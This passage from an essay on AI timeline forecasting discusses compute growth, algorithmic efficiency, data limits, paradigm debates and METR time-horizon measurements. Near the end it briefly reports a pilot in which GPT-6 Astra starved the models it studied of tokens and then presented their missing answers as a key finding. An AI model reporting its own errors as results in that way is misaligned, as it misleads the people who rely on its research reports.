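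A slowdown would not stop progress, since chips would keep getting cheaper and developers would keep adding to the ones they have. The length of the delay would depend mostly on algorithmic progress. Suppose again that effective compute must grow by 12 orders of magnitude, and that it grows 10.7-fold a year from 2020 until 2030. That covers about 10.3 orders of magnitude and leaves 1.7. If spending then stops growing, compute rises only as fast as chips get cheaper, about 1.5-fold a year. If algorithms still improve threefold a year, the remaining growth takes about two and a half years, which delays arrival by about a year. If algorithmic progress stops as well, the remaining growth takes about ten years.

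Whitfill and colleagues model how growth in compute affects AI capability. They measure capability by time horizon, which is how long a task takes a human when an AI agent can complete it with a 50% success rate. They assume that better algorithms come from experiments and that compute limits those experiments. Under these assumptions, algorithmic efficiency grows in the long run in proportion to the compute spent on experiments, so halving the growth of compute also halves the growth of the time horizon.

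They applied this to OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028. On that path, AI would first complete month-long tasks half the time in 2033, rather than in 2029 as a simple extrapolation predicts. At 80 per cent reliability, the delay is seven years. The delays are more informative than the dates, because the extrapolation assumes that time horizons double every seven months, and they have grown faster than that since 2024.

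Whitfill and colleagues' result depends on leaving out research labour. In Davidson's model, AI that does research can keep algorithms improving when compute is scarce. Whitfill and colleagues assume it can't, so their forecast no longer applies if such AI can make rapid progress without many more experiments.

### Algorithms that work better at scale

The size of the models' error on algorithmic progress suggests an objection to forecasting AI timelines from compute. If better methods contributed about as much as extra compute, perhaps ideas are the bottleneck and Sutton's lesson overstates the importance of computation.

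Anson Ho and other researchers estimated in 2024 that language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to find out which ideas produced those gains. They ran ablations on a small modern transformer, removing or replacing one improvement at a time and measuring how much more compute the model then needed to perform equally well.

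Most of the improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate gains gives a factor of 21.7, but the improvements overlapped, and together they produced a factor of only 7.9. Other studies suggested that improvements left out of the experiments, such as better data, would add less than another factor of ten. At small scale, all these improvements together explain less than 100-fold of the supposed 22,000-fold gain.

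They found a likely source of the rest by training models of different sizes. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM, the leading kind of language model before it, grew with compute, from about eightfold at a modest level of performance to 29-fold at a higher one. Extrapolated to the training runs of 2023, at about 10²² FLOP, the advantage of early transformers over LSTMs was 352-fold.

A second change that depended on scale contributed another 3.7. In 2022, DeepMind researchers found that developers had been making their models too large for the amount of text used to train them. This mistake wastes more compute as training runs get larger.

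Including the smaller improvements, the reconstructed gain is 3,360-fold. The two scale-dependent changes account for 88 per cent of it on a logarithmic scale, which suits gains that multiply. The remaining gap to 22,000 is a factor of 6.5, which may come from better data or untested improvements.

The most valuable new methods made better use of more computation and helped much less without it, which is good evidence for Sutton's bitter lesson. Gundlach and colleagues think that at around 10¹⁶ FLOP, algorithms may have improved only 20-fold in a decade, less than the 32-fold gain from Moore's law.

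It may also help explain Cotra's mistake. Her main source measured the compute needed to match a network from 2012, which is a small amount by later standards. If the largest algorithmic gains appear only with large amounts of compute, that measurement was likely to miss them.

The same finding complicates the idea of effective compute, which treats software efficiency and compute as separate quantities, each with its own growth rate. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that if developers keep training the same kind of transformer with 4.1 times more compute each year, the historical trend, its efficiency advantage over an LSTM grows by about 63 per cent a year without any new invention. Its advantage over a slightly older transformer stays at a factor of two.

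The advantage rises 63 per cent for every 4.1-fold increase in training compute, C, so it grows roughly as C^0.35. Effective compute relative to the LSTM is therefore proportional to C × C^0.35, or C^1.35. If C stops growing, the apparent algorithmic progress stops too. A forecaster who slows compute growth after 2030 but leaves algorithms improving threefold a year would be counting gains that depend on faster compute growth. Limits on compute could also make new methods harder to find, because the best ones may look unimpressive in small experiments.

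These conclusions depend on extrapolating far beyond small experiments. The largest model had 29 million parameters, and the LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, about five orders of magnitude below the training runs they are supposed to explain. A modest error in the slope of either line would change the factor of 352 considerably. Researchers have also spent years learning to train large transformers and have done little comparable work on LSTMs, so better-tuned LSTMs might narrow the gap. The experiments don't test the effect of better data or of methods developed since 2023, including training models to reason.

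Epoch AI finds the case for scale dependence suggestive but thinks scale dependence can't be the whole explanation, because capabilities improved in the year before its February 2026 article without much growth in training compute. It attributes much of that improvement to better data. One way to get better data is distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's outputs. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 per cent of the larger model's capabilities using 3 per cent of its training compute. Gains like these could continue for a while after compute growth slows, although the larger model still has to be trained first.

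## Could data limits or the need for a new paradigm defeat a compute forecast?

Better data can keep AI improving for a while after compute stops growing, so a shortage of data could hold AI back even when compute is plentiful. Neither Cotra nor Davidson models that possibility. Both also assume that present methods are good enough, which several researchers dispute.

### The data that Cotra's anchors imply

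Cotra uses the number of data points in her formula only to calculate how much compute training would take. She then asks when somebody could afford that compute, but not where the data would come from. Davidson leaves out data, as he acknowledges, including the environments in which models practise.

Dividing a model's training compute by F, the FLOP it performs per subjective second, gives the length of experience it trains on. For the short-horizon median, this is 10³¹ / 10¹⁶ = 10¹⁵ seconds, or about 30 million years. At three or four words a second, that is roughly 3.5 × 10¹⁵ words.

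Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in *Will we run out of data?* (2024) that the usable stock of public text written by people is about 300 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), or a little over 200 trillion words. They expected developers to be training on all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032. Their first estimate, from 2022, was that good text would run out sooner, but researchers then learned to filter web pages better and to train on the same text several times.

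A short-horizon model would need about 15 times as much text as people have made public. The comparison is rough because Cotra's figures describe the algorithms of 2020, and later methods may learn more from each word. Still, the short-horizon anchor most resembles the training of a language model, and developers would run out of text well before reaching its threshold.

The medium-horizon anchor, which has the largest weight, implies that training would require roughly 100 billion years of experience, in stretches of about nine hours that each end with some signal of how well the model did. Nobody has such data, so developers would have to build environments where models can practise. Holden Karnofsky, in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, defends Cotra's method but concedes that giving a model a huge number of tries at the key tasks may prove prohibitively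 difficult.

Some feedback also takes time that no amount of compute can shorten. In Cotra's formula, a longer horizon only increases the compute needed for each data point. But if the feedback has to come from the outside world, as with a three-year drug trial, the developer also has to wait for it.

### Making data with compute

Developers can get around the shortage of text by having a model generate its own training data. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes successful kinds of attempt more likely. AlphaZero learned chess this way, and only compute limited its supply of games. The same approach suits code, which developers can test automatically, and mathematics problems with known answers.

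Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds faster progress on three measures, which are concentrated in programming and mathematics. A fourth, WeirdML V2, on which models have no external tools, shows no clear acceleration, although it has only about a year of earlier data for comparison. Epoch AI warns that progress may also not have sped up on tasks whose answers are hard to verify.

The other way to turn compute into data is to use synthetic data, which programs or models generate for other models to learn from. In Sequoia Capital's interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton calls synthetic data "a big mistake" because any simulated world is tiny compared with the real one. Javed, his former student, objects that people have to decide which synthetic data is good. For example, someone who wanted a drone that navigates by echolocation, like a bat, would first need experts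 who knew what data to generate.

The interviewer replied that several self-driving car companies had successfully trained their systems mainly in simulation. Javed answered that engineers had built those simulators and fixed them whenever they failed to match real road conditions. That seems true, but the method can still work, though it takes a lot of engineering. Each new field adds work that a compute forecast leaves out, unless AI can do the work itself.

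METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, has tested something close to this by asking models to design new evaluations. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. But METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Models that could design good tests for hard-to-check work would remove much of Javed's bottleneck.

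### Yudkowsky's argument from unknown methods

Suppose developers do find the data. They still need a method that can use it, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, argued in 2021 that the brain can't tell us when they will have one. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. How much compute a task takes depends on the method.
2. Evolution's way of producing intelligence differs from whatever way researchers will find, so the brain's compute is a poor guide to what AGI will need.
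3. Better methods reduce the compute required, and nobody can predict when researchers will discover them.
4. The date of AGI therefore depends on discoveries about which biological figures contain almost no information.

Yudkowsky illustrated the second step with electricity. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would forecast AGI for the year in which computers could draw 20 watts. He thought Cotra had repeated Moravec's mistake with more variables. Her formula relies on estimates of the parameter count and the number of training examples, which might not apply to the design of the first AGI. If AGI came in 2040, he expected it to use a method nobody knew in 2021. If it came in 2025, some researchers might already have known the method in 2021, but Cotra's forecast would still be wrong.

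*Biological Anchors* reports that he still expected AGI earlier than Cotra did, and that he gave the economist Bryan Caplan even odds on 2030, though not entirely seriously. A new paradigm can shorten the wait by lowering T, the amount of compute that would be enough for AGI. But if present methods can't reach AGI, the need for a new paradigm lengthens the wait by d, the time it takes to invent one. The objection therefore supports a wider range of dates, but doesn't by itself favour later ones.

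### Karnofsky's reply

Karnofsky, who helped run Open Philanthropy when Yudkowsky was writing, accepts much of this. He thinks that transformative AI almost certainly won't come from one brute-force training run, and that a breakthrough, perhaps inspired by neuroscience, could make such runs unnecessary. He replies that the anchors put a bound on the date and weren't meant to pinpoint it. Unlike climate modellers, who try to include every major factor and arrive at a best guess of the temperature, Cotra leaves out factors that are almost certain to matter. She does, however, estimate when compute will stop being an obstacle.

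By her estimates, developers could afford training runs about as large as anyone can imagine needing by 2060, and researchers would have had 40 years to solve the other problems. By 2100, developers could afford as many computations as all animals in history have performed. Karnofsky therefore puts the chance of transformative AI at 50 per cent by 2060 and two-thirds by 2100.

Yudkowsky replied that a bound of this kind holds only if the brute-force method would work, and he suspected it wouldn't. He guessed that a model with GPT-3's design, scaled up to the size of the brain, would level off at about the ability one might expect of a GPT-4. Karnofsky thought a design fairly close to GPT-3's was a strong contender, given decades of improvement.

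This is the real disagreement between Karnofsky and Yudkowsky, and events since have favoured Karnofsky. Developers have built models much more capable than GPT-4 without abandoning the basic approach. But they also added large-scale reinforcement learning, so nobody has run the experiment Yudkowsky described.

Karnofsky's case against early dates is weaker. He put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at 10 per cent or more, and had little sympathy for estimates above 50 per cent. The anchors can't justify that upper limit, because a method that needs less compute could appear in any year. By his own account, his case against short timelines rested mostly on the lack of strong arguments for them and on a burden of proof. By 2026, according to Astral Codex Ten, most estimates ran from the late 2020s to the 2040s, and later dates came mainly from people who expected the current paradigm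 to fail.

### Sutton on language models

Sutton himself doubts that the current paradigm will be enough. In 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Richard Sutton*, that it was "an interesting question" whether large language models were a case of the bitter lesson. He said they use massive computation and improve with more of it, up to the limits of the internet, but also rely on a great deal of human knowledge. He expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, which would be another instance of the lesson.

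Sutton's objection is to how language models learn, and it would hold even if text were unlimited. A language model learns to predict what a person would say, which Sutton thinks is different from predicting what will happen. He argues that the model has no goal in the world, so it gets no feedback on whether it said the right thing, and that it doesn't learn from surprises once it is in use.

Patel asked why developers couldn't start with a language model and then train it by reinforcement learning, which had already produced gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton replied that mathematics is closer to planning, whereas a system has to learn the consequences of physical actions in the physical world. He agreed that researchers could in principle start with human knowledge, but said that in practice they get locked into it and lose to methods that scale.

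In the later Sequoia Capital interview, he called language models both a positive and a negative example of the lesson. Javed also thinks that systems need to learn from experience without people in the loop, but his view isn't independent, because the two have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that never stop learning. They aim to build a trillion-parameter system that runs on 20 watts, the power a human brain uses. If they succeeded, a forecast based on the cost of giant data centres could turn out far too late.

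Even if Sutton's history is right, language models might still be the first route to transformative AI, and a forecast depends on the first method that is good enough. AlphaGo began by learning from records of human games, then improved by playing against itself, and in 2016 it beat one of the world's best players. AlphaZero later did better without any human games. Learning purely from experience won in the long run, as Sutton would predict, but the program that started from human knowledge was the first to pass human level.

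### Are reasoning models a new paradigm?

The reasoning models that appeared in 2024 are the best recent test of how accurate a compute forecast remains when methods change. Developers make these models by training language models further, with reinforcement learning, to write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. This takes extra compute both in training and each time the model works on a problem.

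Reasoning models don't count as a new paradigm if a new paradigm has to be something other than a more efficient version of present methods. They keep the transformer and the training on text, and add more of the learning and search that Sutton recommended in 2019. A forecaster who expected progress to come from general methods that use computation would have been right about the kind of system that emerged.

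The same forecaster would probably have got the speed wrong. *METR Time Horizons*, a 2026 analysis, estimates that the length of software tasks AI can complete grew about threefold a year before 2024 and has grown about tenfold a year since. It links the change to reinforcement learning and forecasts slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once this kind of training takes up a sizeable share of compute spending. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, also thinks that part of the recent speed-up came from AI progress becoming easier, for example through reinforcement learning, rather than from greater research effort. His 2023 model could represent this only as faster growth in software efficiency, and it could not predict when the change would come.

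### What models could do in late 2026

Progress on tasks with checkable answers hasn't started to slow, as it should have if present methods were close to a ceiling. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that METR's time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or tenfold a year. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced this measure by timing experts on mainly software tasks. The 50 per cent horizon, which is how long experts need for tasks that a model completes half the time, was about an hour in March 2025. On METR's new, harder tasks, public models now reach up to 27 hours.

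Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people two minutes are nearly as hard for AI as those taking 30. Raising an AI's time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours. This may have exaggerated earlier progress, but it can't explain the rise from one hour to 27 hours, because the leading models were already past the two-to-30-minute range.

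Cotra's effective horizon length describes how long it takes a model to get feedback during training, whereas the similarly named horizons in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describe what a finished model can do. Rewriting a large program in another language might take a person months, but automatic tests can give feedback on each piece within seconds. Choosing a research project might take an afternoon, and it can be years before anyone knows whether the choice was good.

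A time horizon of 27 hours therefore doesn't imply that developers trained the model on tasks with 27 hours between signals. It is some evidence that they didn't need to, which favours Cotra's lower-compute anchors, at least for work that breaks down into checkable steps. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) suggests that many long projects are bundles of shorter tasks. If so, agents that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might make progress on projects of any size. She doubts this would work completely, since dividing up a six-month project cleanly enough might take two months.

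AI performs much worse on real work than METR's results suggest. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares internal data from OpenAI and Google with estimates extrapolated from those results. At 80 per cent reliability, the estimated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. If the estimated and internal horizons both grew tenfold a year, a 33-fold gap would amount to a delay of only a year and a half. But Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than that between June and October.

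Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that Epoch AI tested six models on its own staff's work and that none met the standard it expects of employees on any task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent when graded against that standard, 17 points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index. If models with similar general scores can differ this much at real work, effective compute is also unlikely to predict performance at real work closely.

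The mistakes in an earlier round of the test were mostly failures of judgement. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was studying too few tokens, so 22 per cent of runs returned no answer. GPT-6 Astra then presented the missing answers as a key finding about those models. In general, the models taking the test did better at clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis than at open-ended work, as one would expect if reinforcement learning helps most where answers are easy to check.

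The finding that models failed every task is less damning than it sounds. Hong and colleagues had already removed one task, making a basic chart, because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first try. If Epoch keeps dropping tasks as models master them, models will keep failing the remaining tasks no matter how much of the staff's work they have taken over.
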